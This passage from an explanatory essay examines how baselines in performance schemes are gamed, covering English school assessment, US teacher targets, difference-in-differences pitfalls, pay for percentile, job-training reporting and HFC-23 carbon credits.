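Macartney's remedy is to lower α until it equals γ, so that the target rises no faster than the score. In the invented example, the target would be 50% of the prior score instead of 70%. But because the bonus is all or nothing, a school that is sure to beat an easy target has little reason to try harder. The state would therefore reduce the ratchet but weaken incentives this year.

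It seems the state could avoid that cost by adding the same number of points to every school's target. The targets would be hard again, and the ratchet would not return, because no school can change the number added.

A more serious difficulty is that the model has only one γ, so it assumes that a point gained through extra teaching lasts as long as a point that reflects a pupil's ability. Earlier evidence suggests that the effects of teaching fade faster. Suppose that 70% of a difference in ability survives to the next year, but only 35% of a gain from extra teaching. With α at 0.7, the target is fair to schools with weak intakes, but for each point gained through extra teaching, the school loses 0.35 points against next year's target. With α at 0.35, that loss disappears, but a school whose pupils start 20 points ahead because of ability gets an unearned advantage of 0.35 × 20 = 7 points.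 No single α avoids both problems, and last year's score doesn't show how much of it came from teaching.

### Infant schools and primary schools

In England, most young children attend a primary school until they are 11. Others attend an infant school until 7 and then a separate junior school. For years, the results at age 7 were the final outcome for an infant school but the baseline for a primary school, which the government judged on progress from 7 to 11. This gave infant schools a reason to mark generously and primary schools a reason to mark harshly.

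FFT Education Datalab compared separate infant and junior schools with all-through primary schools. Children in infant schools made unusually good progress between 5 and 7, and children in junior schools made unusually poor progress between 7 and 11, but over the whole period from 5 to 11 the two systems did equally well. A problem with the age-7 results is a more likely explanation than infant schools being consistently excellent and junior schools consistently bad by exactly offsetting amounts.

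External markers graded the age-7 tests until 2003, when the government handed the marking to schools. Before then, infant schools' results were only slightly higher than primary schools'. Afterwards the gap widened sharply, especially for the strongest pupils. When infant schools merged into all-through primaries, their apparent advantage faded.

Junior schools had long blamed infant schools for inflating results, and some evidence supports them. A government-funded study in west Cumbria (reported in Tes, 2006) repeated the age-7 tests the following autumn with 339 children in eight schools. Almost one in five had reached the top grade in writing at the end of Year 2, but none did in the autumn. Scores fell less in the two primary schools than in the six junior schools. John Pugh, head of one junior school, said that infant schools felt more pressure to give borderline children the benefit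 of the doubt. The rules also let teachers give extra time and adult support.

Most of the other findings fit either explanation. When an infant school becomes part of a primary, it loses its reason to inflate results and gains a reason to depress them, so its advantage should fade whichever motive was stronger. Equal progress from age 5 to 11 also doesn't show who distorted the score in between.

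After 2003, scores in primary schools fell dramatically while those in infant schools stayed stable, according to Tes' *Are schools altering results* (2015). This is the best evidence on what caused the wider gap between them. If the cause had been inflation in infant schools, their scores should have risen. Inflation could explain the gap only if teacher assessment would have lowered scores everywhere and infant schools inflated theirs by just enough to cancel the fall. That is possible but would be a coincidence, so the evidence favours depressed baselines in primary schools, though infant schools may have been somewhat generous as well.

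It is harder to show that primary teachers marked down on purpose. Teachers who also work with older children may have a stricter idea of what the top level means at age 7, which would affect scores only once teachers did the marking. The scoring rules also gave them reason for caution, because a child who only just reached the top level counted the same as one who reached it easily. Rebecca Allen, then director of Education Datalab, told Tes that this was not cheating, that not every primary school was likely to be doing it, and that teachers were probably acting in their school's interest without instructions from the head. Ruth Whymark, a London headteacher, doubted the theory because inspectors would notice poor progress in the first years of school.

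### When one school's result becomes another's baseline

At age 11 the incentive for primary schools reverses, because the result now counts as their outcome. The same result is also the baseline for the child's secondary school.

FFT Education Datalab's *Difficult questions about some schools' key stage 2 results* (2018) describes a secondary school with eight main feeder schools. Pupils from one of them, School H, had an average Progress 8 score of −1.9, almost two grades per subject below pupils elsewhere with similar results at 11. Of the 23 pupils from School H, 18 had arrived with very high marks, and only four made better than average progress. Pupils from School H had done about as badly in the previous two years. Ofsted rated School H outstanding and criticised the secondary school for the progress of its most able pupils.

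This can greatly lower a secondary school's score. If 23 of the 150 pupils in a year score −1.9 and the other 127 average zero, the school's score falls to about −0.29.

Around 30 primary schools in England had former pupils who averaged at least a grade per subject below expectations over three years, even after the researchers allowed for which secondary school they attended. No primary school had former pupils equally far above expectations, although luck should produce outliers in both directions. The imbalance fits the incentives, since a primary school gains from high results at 11 and has no reason to lower them to improve a secondary school's progress score.

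FFT Education Datalab did not establish the cause. In *Cheating at key stage 2 SATs*, a Schools Week opinion piece, Laura McInerney considers cheating and relentless test practice the most likely explanations. She cites a survey in which 8% of teachers said they had been asked to point out wrong answers to children, and 11% said they had been asked to give a child undocumented help with reading or writing. Intense practice could produce the same pattern without rule-breaking if children learned to pass the test and little else.

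The government planned to cap extremely low scores for individual pupils, but that would probably do little for this secondary school, where a whole group of pupils scored about two grades below their predictions. FFT Education Datalab recommended adjusting for primary schools with unusually high results and using more than one measure to identify schools that are performing badly.

### Targets that teachers set for themselves

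Value-added models cover only the 20% to 30% of US teachers whose subjects and grades have state tests. To evaluate the others, many states turned to student learning objectives, which are targets that teachers set for their own pupils at the start of the year. By 2015, about 30 states recommended or required them. Because these teachers set their own baselines, they can get low ones without having to influence a formula.

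In *Making a Tough Choice*, Atteberry and LaCour (2021) studied seven struggling schools in a south-eastern district between 2011–12 and 2014–15. Each autumn, teachers looked at a pupil's past scores and chose a target for each spring test, and the principal then reviewed the targets. A teacher received between $2,500 and $5,000 if at least half of her pupils met their targets. The maximum was about a tenth of the average salary.

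Teachers had an obvious incentive to set low targets, yet pupils missed about 40% of roughly 34,000 targets. On the state English test, the typical target was 0.27 standard deviations above the score predicted statistically from the pupil's earlier results and background. On the other tests, it was close to the prediction or slightly below it. Atteberry and LaCour conclude that teachers either did not or could not act purely in their own interest.

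The 40% is less reassuring than it looks, because a teacher needed only half of her pupils to meet their targets to earn a bonus, so she still earned one if 40% missed theirs. The results for the state mathematics test don't rule out manipulation either. Target and score are both measured in standard deviations from the district average.

| School year | Average target | Average score | Targets met |
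|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | −0.24 | −0.53 | 38% |
| 2012–13 | −0.82 | −0.52 | 63% |
| 2013–14 | −1.04 | −0.51 | 76% |
| 2014–15 | −0.83 | −0.44 | 67% |

Most pupils missed their targets in the first year. Teachers then cut the targets by more than half a standard deviation, although scores hardly changed. By the third year, the targets were too low by nearly twice as much as they had been too high in the first, so the cut seems too large to be just the correction of an honest mistake. Targets for the other three tests did not fall by a comparable amount.

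Low targets might also harm pupils directly. Atteberry and LaCour found that pupils tended to do better on the tests for which they had higher targets that year. Teachers may have known which subjects a child was good at, but high expectations could also have helped. If raising a target by one point raises the pupil's score by k points, the pupil's margin over the target changes by k − 1. If k is less than 1, the teacher improves her chances of meeting the target by setting it low, even though the pupil learns less.

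### Testing children when they start school

England has moved the starting point for measuring progress in primary schools from age 7 to the first weeks of school. The Reception Baseline Assessment became compulsory in September 2021 for children starting reception, the school year in which they turn five. It covers early mathematics, literacy, communication and language. According to *Information for teachers reception baseline assessment*, the government plans to publish the first progress measures based on it in summer 2028, when the children who started in 2021–22 finish Year 6.

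When the baseline was taken at age 7, a primary school that taught its youngest children well raised its own target for the next four years. Moving the baseline to age 4 or 5 removes this effect, and the early teaching counts in the school's favour.

Schools also have much less time to influence the result, but their own staff still give the assessment. The *2026 reception baseline assessment assessment and reporting arrangements* require it within six weeks of a child starting reception. A computer system marks some questions and the member of staff marks the others. The *2026 reception baseline assessment administration guidance* says this person should already know the child. That helps a nervous four-year-old, but it leaves the judgement to someone whose school benefits from a low score. In adapted versions, the *2026 reception baseline assessment modified administration guidance* lets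 staff select "No response" to skip a question they consider unsuitable. A school could also test children in their first few days, before they have settled in.

Teachers get short written statements about each child, and the baseline scores stay hidden from schools until Year 6, according to an academic abstract on EdCentral. This makes it difficult to lower scores by a precise amount, but teachers still know that a wrong answer lowers the score. Allen warned in 2015 that baseline assessments by schools could come under the same pressure as the age-7 results. No progress measure has been published yet, so it is too early to say whether she was right.

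An earlier baseline is also a worse predictor. Education Datalab's *Seven things you might not know about our schools* (2016) found that only 55% of pupils ended up close to the level at 11 that their age-7 results predicted. A test at 4 will presumably predict less well, so baseline error will be larger, especially for small schools. But weak prediction also reduces the gain from marking children down. If a point on the reception test raises the expected result at 11 by only 0.3 points, a school gains only 0.3 points by marking a child down by one.

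The government delayed a new version of the assessment until 2025–26. Schools Week's *New reception baseline test needs further development work* reported that Ofqual, the exams regulator, had wanted more work on it before its launch. In the current version, children answer some of the questions on a touchscreen. Tes' *Early years experts demand ‘urgent review’ of RBA* (2026) reports that more than 130 prominent figures in education asked for an urgent review in September 2026, arguing that the touchscreen questions contradict the government's own advice on screen time for young children.

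The timetable could still change. Tes' *Revealed* (2026) describes government plans, published in late November, to consult on adding some compulsory tests and removing others. *Primary shake-up could widen disadvantage, say experts* (Lucas, 2026) reports warnings that the changes to primary assessment could leave poorer pupils further behind.

Another risk of recording a baseline years in advance is that nobody can go back and collect it if something goes wrong. England has no Progress 8 scores for 2025 and 2026 because the tests those pupils would have taken at 11 were cancelled. It had already lost the scores for 2020 and 2021, when pupils did not sit the exams at 16. Pupils who take their exams in 2027 do have results from age 11, so the Department for Education will be able to calculate the measure again.

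Leckie and Prior's University of Bristol briefing advised the government not to fill the gap. With age-7 results as the baseline, the share of schools in the two most extreme performance bands would have doubled from 5% to 10%. The infant-school evidence suggests another objection. If all-through primaries were still marking seven-year-olds harshly, a secondary school that took most of its pupils from them would have had a lower baseline than one that took most of its pupils from separate infant and junior schools, and its pupils' progress would have looked better as a result.

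## Difference-in-differences and baselines taken from a comparison group

A school that supplies its own starting score can lower it. It has less control over a baseline that depends on people outside the school. Evaluators of public programmes often build one with difference-in-differences, which assumes that the people in a programme would otherwise have changed by as much as a comparison group did. (Macartney's triple difference, which separated grade 5 from grade 4, adds one more subtraction.)

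### Fast food in New Jersey and Pennsylvania

On 1 April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the rise and again seven to eight months after. The table shows the average number of workers per restaurant, counting each part-timer as half.

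| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.1 |

Write T for the average in the treated group, here New Jersey, and C for the average in the comparison group. The baseline is

B = T(before) + [C(after) − C(before)],

and the estimated effect is

T(after) − B = [T(after) − T(before)] − [C(after) − C(before)].

New Jersey's baseline is 20.4 − 2.1 = 18.3 workers, so the estimated effect is 21.0 − 18.3 = 2.7 extra workers per restaurant (2.76 before rounding). This was surprising because standard theory predicts that a higher minimum wage reduces employment. But employment in New Jersey rose by only 0.6 workers per restaurant. Most of the estimate comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so it depends on the assumption that New Jersey would have seen the same fall without the increase in its minimum wage.

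Card and Krueger checked this with New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5.00 or more, which the law barely affected. Among restaurants with figures from both surveys, these high-wage restaurants lost an average of 2.16 workers, and Pennsylvania restaurants lost 2.28. The similar losses are good support for the baseline because the high-wage restaurants faced the same state economy as New Jersey's low-wage ones.

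The data were harder to defend. *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, a re-evaluation by Neumark and Wascher, used payroll records from 230 restaurants. Employment changes had a standard deviation three times as large in the telephone survey as in the payroll data, and Neumark and Wascher concluded that the wage rise had reduced employment. In *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, Card and Krueger (1998) traced the disagreement to a few restaurants owned by one franchisee, who had supplied the original Pennsylvania payroll data. After they adjusted for how often restaurants reported their payroll, hours grew equally in both states. I think the evidence for job gains is weak and the evidence for job losses is not much stronger.

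### An assumption about a number nobody observes

The method gives the right answer on average if

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | treated] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | comparison],

where Y(0) is again the outcome without the programme. This is the parallel-trends assumption. It allows the groups to start at different levels, but without the programme they must change by the same amount. The left-hand side contains the number of people New Jersey restaurants would have employed in late 1992 without the wage rise. Nobody can observe that, so nobody can test the assumption directly.

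The baseline also depends on whether the comparison group's change is measured in workers or as a percentage. Pennsylvania restaurants lost 2.1 workers on average, or 9%. If New Jersey restaurants would have lost 9% instead of 2.1 workers, their baseline is 18.6 and the effect falls from 2.7 to 2.4. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if the two groups had started further apart.

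Researchers usually check whether the groups' outcomes moved together in earlier years. If they did, the same forces were probably acting on both groups, so it is more plausible that the outcomes would have kept moving together without the programme. But a factory could still close in one place in the month the programme starts. Governments also sometimes choose when to start a programme based on how they expect conditions to change.

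A second difficulty is that tests of earlier trends often can't detect a worrying difference. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, illustrate this with Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They compare counties in states that expanded it in 2014 with counties in states that had not done so by 2019. Between 2013 and 2014, adult deaths rose by 3.7 per 100,000 in the expansion counties and by 6.3 in the others, for an estimated effect of −2.6. (That weights counties by population. With equal weight for every county the estimate is +0.1, which answers a different question, about the average county instead of the average adult.)

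The differences in earlier trends averaged about 2.3 deaths, more than all but one of the estimated effects from 2014 onwards. Many researchers would still consider the test of earlier trends passed, because none of those differences was statistically significant.

A sensitivity test that Rambachan and Roth published in 2023 makes better use of the earlier data by calculating the range of possible effects if parallel trends failed by no more than a stated amount. The largest yearly divergence before the expansion was about 4 deaths. If the divergence in 2014 could have been that large, the effect lies between −6.6 and +1.4, and sampling error widens the range to between −11.1 and +5.1. These data are therefore compatible with a large fall in deaths or a substantial rise. Baker and colleagues prefer such ranges to judging a graph by eye. They offer the example for teaching, not as the best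 estimate of Medicaid's effect.

*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) argues that even this test can be too reassuring, because it uses past differences between the groups to measure possible errors. Suppose employment in each of two towns rose by one percentage point a year for a decade. One town then starts a programme and its employment rises by another point, while employment in the other falls by three. Difference-in-differences estimates the programme's effect at four points, and the perfect match in earlier years makes the result look robust. But if employment in the first town would have kept rising at its earlier rate without the programme, the programme had no effect. The paper recommends treating a result as fragile when such alternative baselines disagree.

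Many researchers proceed only if the test finds no difference between the earlier trends, but *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that this distorts the results that pass. It proposes instead extending the earlier pattern in the gap between the groups. If the gap between two towns had widened by one point a year, the baseline would continue that widening, whereas ordinary difference-in-differences would hold the gap constant. This improves the baseline if the cause of the widening persists, but introduces a new error if it doesn't.

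### Ashenfelter's dip

Training programmes for unemployed people predictably break the parallel-trends assumption. People often enrol because they have just lost a job or some of their hours, so their earnings are unusually low when the programme starts and would have partly recovered without it. The pattern is called Ashenfelter's dip, after the economist Orley Ashenfelter, who concluded that random assignment was the only credible solution. A teacher who inherits a class after an unusually bad year gets a similar advantage.

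Here are some invented monthly earnings.

| | Two years before | Just before enrolling | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | $1,500 | $900 | $1,500 |
| The same people without training | $1,500 | $900 | $1,400 |
| Comparison group | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1,650 |

The training raises earnings by $100 a month. If "before" means just before enrolling, the trainees gain $600 and the comparison group gains $50, so difference-in-differences gives $550, most of which is recovery from the dip. Moving "before" back two years avoids the dip, but the trainees then gain $0 and the comparison group still gains $50. The estimate becomes −$50 because it treats the lasting part of the trainees' loss as an effect of the programme.

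*The Pre-programme Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* (Heckman and Smith, 1999) estimates the counterfactual from a large US experiment that randomly turned away some applicants for job training. These applicants' earnings grew afterwards without any training. In most demographic groups, the usual comparison groups of non-participants showed no such growth, so difference-in-differences tended to exaggerate the benefits of training. The estimates also depended heavily on which periods were chosen as "before" and "after".

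Adjusting for past earnings was not enough to remove the bias. Heckman and Smith found that changes in people's labour-force status, such as losing a job and starting to look for another, drove enrolment more than changes in earnings did. Using such information to estimate each person's chance of enrolling, and then comparing participants with non-participants who had a similar chance, removed much of the bias.

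An agency paid on the naive estimate has a reason to recruit people at the bottom of a dip, when their baseline is too low. It could then earn $550 of credit for $100 of benefit without falsifying anything.

### Effects that start before the programme

The "before" figure can also be wrong because people act early on a change they know is coming. New Jersey's legislature had approved the $5.05 minimum wage in early 1990, two years before it took effect. If each restaurant had already cut one job in preparation, the starting figure of 20.4 and the baseline would both be one too low. The full effect would then be a gain of 1.7 workers instead of 2.7.

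That is possible, but probably not a large problem here. Starting wages were very similar in the two states at the first survey. In March 1992 the legislature also voted to phase the increase in over two years, but fell just short of the margin needed to override the governor's veto, so restaurant owners could not be sure of the full rise.

Anticipation can be more serious when people gain by waiting. If a council announces in March that it will subsidise home insulation from September, some households will postpone work planned for spring. The spring figure falls, the autumn figure rises, and both changes add to the subsidy's estimated effect. Baker and colleagues suggest dating a programme from its announcement if the announcement affected the outcome. When researchers doubt both the start date and the parallel trends, *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends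 Violations* (2026) offers a way to test how much a result depends on the two assumptions together.

### When early adopters become the baseline

Many programmes start in different places at different times. Researchers long handled this with a two-way fixed-effects regression, which gives each place and each year its own constant and estimates a single effect for the programme. But this regression can use places already in the programme as a baseline for places that join later.

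Suppose two towns would each have scored 10 every year without a programme. Northtown starts it in year 2 and Southtown in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Southtown | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The programme raised the score by 2 in each town's first year and by 8 in Northtown's second, so its average effect was 4. The regression gives −1. It averages two comparisons:

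- From year 1 to year 2, Northtown rises by 2 and Southtown by 0, a difference of +2.
- From year 2 to year 3, Southtown rises by 2 and Northtown by 6, a difference of −4.

By year 3, Northtown's change is itself mostly an effect of the programme, but the regression subtracts it as if it were an ordinary trend. In terms of the true effects, the estimate is

(Northtown, year 2) + ½(Southtown, year 3) − ½(Northtown, year 3) = 2 + 1 − 4 = −1.

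Econometricians call the minus sign in front of Northtown's second year a negative weight. It makes the programme appear less effective when it works better in that year.

The modern methods avoid using treated places as a baseline. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method compares each group of adopters with places that have not yet started, then averages the results with weights that can't be negative. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess's method fits the regression only to untreated observations and uses it to predict what treated places would have scored without treatment. Neither method can recover the year 3 effects from these two towns, because no untreated town is left. If a third, untreated town stayed at 10 throughout, both methods would get all three effects right.

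Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, examined how often this matters in practice by using AI agents to replicate 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers. Switching to a modern method changed the sign in 14.9% of comparisons for the averaging approach and 12.0% for the prediction approach, but many of those estimates were close to zero or imprecise. After allowing for noise, Hull estimates a 0.7% to 2.4% chance that the old regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign. The modern methods are less precise than the old regression, with standard errors that are on average 40% larger for the averaging approach and 9% larger for the prediction approach.

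The results look worse in business research. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same procedure to 355 estimates from 40 papers and found sign changes in 25.1% and 18.0% of comparisons. The disagreements were concentrated in a few papers, in data where units entered and left, and in studies where every unit eventually adopted the treatment. With so few papers, a single one can change the totals considerably. Still, studies where every unit is eventually treated deserve extra suspicion.

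Baker and colleagues advise researchers to say which groups they assume would have moved in parallel, estimate each simple two-group comparison, and only then combine the estimates. This at least shows the reader where every baseline came from.

### Gaining from a competitor's bad year

Besides being a source of error, the comparison group gives the party being scored a new way to lower its baseline, because that party's score improves whenever the group does badly.

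Refusing to help the comparison group is probably the easiest way to exploit a baseline taken from it. Suppose a school invents a reading course that raises its pupils' scores by 6 points relative to a neighbouring school. If it shares the course and the neighbour's pupils gain 2 points, more children read better, but the first school's measured gain falls to 4 points.

Active sabotage works in the same way. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argues that firms which reward workers relative to one another should narrow the gap in pay to reduce uncooperative behaviour. Suppose two workers are competing for one promotion, and hiding a useful file from the other might raise a worker's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Hiding the file is worth $500 if the promotion is worth $10,000, but only $200 if it is worth $4,000. A worker who would give up $300 to avoid guilt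 and conflict will hide the file only for the larger prize. But a smaller prize also weakens the reason to work hard, so Lazear concludes that some pay compression is efficient, not that everyone should earn the same.

The baseline is also easier to manipulate when the comparison group is small. If the baseline is the average of n other classes, lowering one class's result by d points lowers the baseline by only d/n. Sabotaging another class therefore gains the full d points if it is the only comparison, but only d/100 if it is one of a hundred. The members of a small group can also more easily agree to work less, which leaves their relative scores unchanged if all their results fall by the same amount.

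Some real schemes use fairly closed groups. Courty and Marschke, in *Performance Incentives with Award Constraints*, describe a large US training organisation with about 50 pools of agencies, each pool sharing a limited budget for awards. Where a large award for one agency leaves less for the others, each agency has some reason to hope the others do badly. This doesn't show that any agency acted on that incentive. Direct measurements of sabotage are scarce, partly because withheld help leaves no record. *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* presents field evidence that the risk of sabotage influences which pay schemes workers choose, which suggests that workers take the danger seriously.

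A programme can inflate its measured effect without sabotaging the comparison group, by choosing one that did badly. If employment in the programme's town rose by 4 percentage points, and in three plausible comparison towns it changed by +3, +1 and −2, the programme can report an effect of 1, 3 or 6 percentage points. Sellers of forest carbon credits may have a similar choice of comparison forests. The defence is to have someone else name the comparison group before the results exist. Card and Krueger surveyed their Pennsylvania restaurants before the wage rise, so they could not have chosen Pennsylvania because of what happened there afterwards.

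### Pay for percentile

*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2012) proposes paying teachers on relative results without relying on the test's scale. The education authority places each pupil in a comparison set with others who had similar earlier scores. At the end of the year it ranks the pupils within each set, and a teacher's bonus depends on how her pupils rank.

Suppose a pupil starts at 50 and finishes at 64, while four pupils elsewhere who also started at 50 finish at 58, 61, 63 and 66. She beats three of the four, so she contributes 75% to her teacher's average. Barlevy and Neal show that, under certain conditions, a scheme like this leads teachers to put in the socially best amount of effort.

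The scheme uses only the order of the results. If someone stretches the scale so that the four finish at 58, 70, 80 and 95 and she finishes at 85, she still beats three. So nobody gains by corrupting the scale or the process that makes one year's scores comparable with the next. The authority can also set a different kind of test every year, which takes away the reward for drilling pupils in one format. It doesn't matter if one year's test is harder, because the other pupils in the set take it too. But ranks can't show whether pupils as a whole are improving, so Barlevy and Neal would track that with a separate test that has no rewards attached.

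The starting score can still be manipulated. If the teacher can get the same girl to score 45 at the start, her new competitors might finish at 54, 57, 60 and 63. She now beats all four and contributes 100%. Selection and cheating on the final test also remain possible. The ratchet can return if a school keeps its pupils for several years, because a better result this year gives a pupil stronger competitors next year. Sabotage becomes unattractive if the authority draws each set of competitors from many schools, but it is more tempting if they are in the next classroom.

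Trials suggest that pay for percentile improves learning. In *Pay by Design*, researchers randomly assigned teachers in 216 schools in western China to different bonus schemes. Pay for percentile produced better results than bonuses based on a class's average score or average gain, and pupils across the range of achievement benefited. *The impact of pay-for-percentile incentive on low-achieving students in rural China* tested a version that paid more for progress by weak pupils and found that it raised achievement by 0.10 standard deviations on average and 0.15 among low achievers. These results make the scheme worth trying elsewhere, but a trial does not give teachers years to learn how to lower a starting score.

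### Choosing when a result counts

US job-training agencies found that they could also exploit the date of the final measurement. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the main federal training programme of the 1980s and 1990s, agencies earned awards partly for the share of trainees who had a job when they left the programme. An agency had some freedom to decide when a trainee officially left, so it could keep an unemployed trainee enrolled after the training had ended.

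Suppose an agency receives an award if at least 60% of the trainees it records as leaving that year have jobs. It has recorded 100 leavers, and 10 other trainees have finished their training without finding work.

| Leavers with jobs so far | Rate if the 10 stay on the books | Rate if the agency records all 10 now | Best choice for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70% | 64% | Record them now, since the award is safe |
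| 62 | 62% | 56% | Wait until next year |
| 50 | 50% | 45% | Record them now, since the award is lost |

The ten people are equally unemployed in every row. Only the agency's distance from the target has changed.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied whether this kind of strategic reporting was merely an accounting trick. They found that it had a negative effect on the programme's true goal, which meant that trainees lost out.

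Such behaviour is usually hidden, so the two economists also proposed an indirect test in *A General Test of Gaming*. It compares how closely a measure tracks the organisation's true goal before and after rewards are tied to the measure. A weaker link afterwards suggests gaming, and they found one in data from a public organisation.

Even an honestly timed result could be a poor guide to what the training achieved. *The Performance of Performance Standards* found that the short-run measures used to judge the training centres were only weakly related to their long-run impact, and sometimes negatively. It also found that choosing the applicants most likely to score well had little effect on the programme's efficiency. If scores are such a poor predictor of who benefits from training, an agency that picks trainees for their likely scores will not reliably pick those whom training would help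 most, or least.

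## Payments for reductions against a projected baseline

Funders reward a job-training agency for ending up above a reference value. Grid operators and buyers of carbon credits pay people for ending up below one. The contract is

payment = p × (B − X),

where X is the electricity that the seller uses or the gas that it emits, B is an estimate of what X would otherwise have been, and p is the price per unit. A low X is now the good result, so the seller wants a high baseline, whereas a teacher wants a low one.

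### A factory that earns money by changing nothing

Suppose a factory uses 50 MWh of electricity every working day and pays $80 per MWh. A grid operator offers it $100 for every MWh saved over the next 60 working days, and sets the baseline at the factory's average daily use in the five days before the scheme starts. Each MWh the factory actually saves costs it $70 in lost production, net of the savings on its electricity bill.

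| What the factory does | Baseline | Daily use in the scheme | Payment | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as usual | 50 | 50 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Really cuts 10 MWh a day | 50 | 40 | $60,000 | $42,000 | $18,000 |
| Enrols straight after an unusually busy week | 55 | 50 | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Leaves machines idling in the baseline week | 70 | 50 | $120,000 | $8,000 | $112,000 |

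In the last row, the factory earns about six times as much as it would from a real cut, and it uses 100 MWh more than it would have without the scheme. The result in the third row can occur without any deception, because some factories will always be coming off a busy week, and those factories have the most to gain from signing up.

Once the operator has fixed the baseline, the independence result applies again. Each MWh saved earns $100 whether the baseline is 50 or 70, so a factory that has inflated its baseline would still gain by making the cut at $70 per MWh. If cutting cost $110 per MWh, the factory would cut nothing and still collect its $120,000. With carbon credits, an inflated baseline can also increase emissions, because the buyer uses each credit to justify emitting another tonne.

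### Waste gas worth more than the product

Chemical plants make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. The process also yields a few per cent of HFC-23, a waste gas that the carbon-market rules treated as 11,700 times as warming as carbon dioxide. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the Kyoto Protocol, gave plants in developing countries one tradable credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they kept out of the air. Burning a tonne of HFC-23 therefore earned up to 11,700 credits. Carbon Market Watch (2011), a campaign group, counted 288 million credits issued to 19 such projects, about half of all the credits the CDM had issued by then.

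The baseline was the HFC-23 that a plant would have released without the scheme. In practice the rules used the amount that the plant actually made, up to two caps, which the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* describes. HCFC-22 output counted only up to the plant's highest yearly output between 2000 and 2004. The waste rate w, meaning tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22, counted only up to 3% or the plant's lowest yearly rate in that period, whichever was lower. Ignoring small deductions,

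credits = 11,700 × min(output, output cap) × min(w, rate cap).

The panel recognized early on that plants might change their production to raise their baselines, and it responded with the caps. But below the caps, a plant could still raise its baseline by making more waste.

A plant had a strong financial incentive not to reduce its waste rate (w). At a rate of 3%, each tonne of HCFC-22 it made earned 351 credits. These were worth $2,457 at $7 a credit, which was close to the 2011 market price according to the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001*. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) put the running cost of burning the waste gas at about 8 cents per credit, or $28 per tonne of HCFC-22. A plant that cut its waste rate from 3% to 2% would have lost $819 of credits on every tonne.

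*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it, and that CDM rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. The plant records in Carbon Market Watch's request show that yearly waste rates ranged from 1.64% to 5.44% between 2000 and 2004, and varied a good deal over time at many plants. Once credits were available, eleven plants settled at or just above their own caps. Another reported a rate below its cap in its first monitoring period and above it in every later one.

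Two plants reached their annual cap on creditable output early and could then earn no credits for a whole monitoring period. Both produced waste gas at a much lower rate during that period. One averaged 1.1% for five months, although its lowest yearly rate from 2002 to 2004 had been 1.64%. If it would have run at 1.1% without the credits, about a third of the credits it could earn at 1.64% were for gas it made in order to burn. A third plant produced 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its cap, then cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. The Methodologies Panel counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached the cap.

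Only two plants had a credit-free period, which is a small sample, and the panel notes that the waste rate also depends on the catalyst and on how hard a plant is running. But the plant at 1.1% was making its usual amount of HCFC-22 at the time, and it would be quite a coincidence for eleven plants to end up just above eleven different caps. The net damage is harder to judge because some plants also burned gas above the cap, for which they got no credits, and the panel thought they would have released at least part of it without the scheme.

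### Russia removes the caps

Russian plants provided a clearer test. They earned credits under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's parallel scheme for industrialised countries. Two of the projects started with the CDM's caps, but a new calculation removed them in June 2011, retroactive to January 2010. At the time, credits sold for more than €10 each.

*Has JI reduced GHG emissions?* (2015), by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, examines monitoring data from four plants at two sites, two making HCFC-22 and two making sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even stronger greenhouse gas. All four abruptly increased their waste gas when doing so began to earn more credits, and kept it high. Most of the increase came from a higher waste rate and little from higher output, so demand for the products can't explain it. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess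 credits, or 66% to 79% of all those issued for the periods without caps.

The waste went up after the limit disappeared, which is about as close as the carbon-market evidence gets to showing a seller raising its own baseline. This evidence is more direct than a cluster of plants near a limit, from which a motive has to be inferred. An independent auditor had approved the figures, even though some were physically impossible, such as negative leaks.

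### Lower caps, and a ban

The CDM's Executive Board suspended the HFC-23 method in 2010. The Methodologies Panel recommended a new rate cap of 1.0%, slightly below the lowest rate on record. Under that cap, no plant could gain by raising its rate, since every achievable rate was already over the cap. A plant could still gain by making more HCFC-22, because each tonne up to the output cap would bring 117 credits, worth $819 at $7 each. Carbon Market Watch had proposed a rate cap of 0.2%, which would have reduced the value of the credits to about $164 per tonne.

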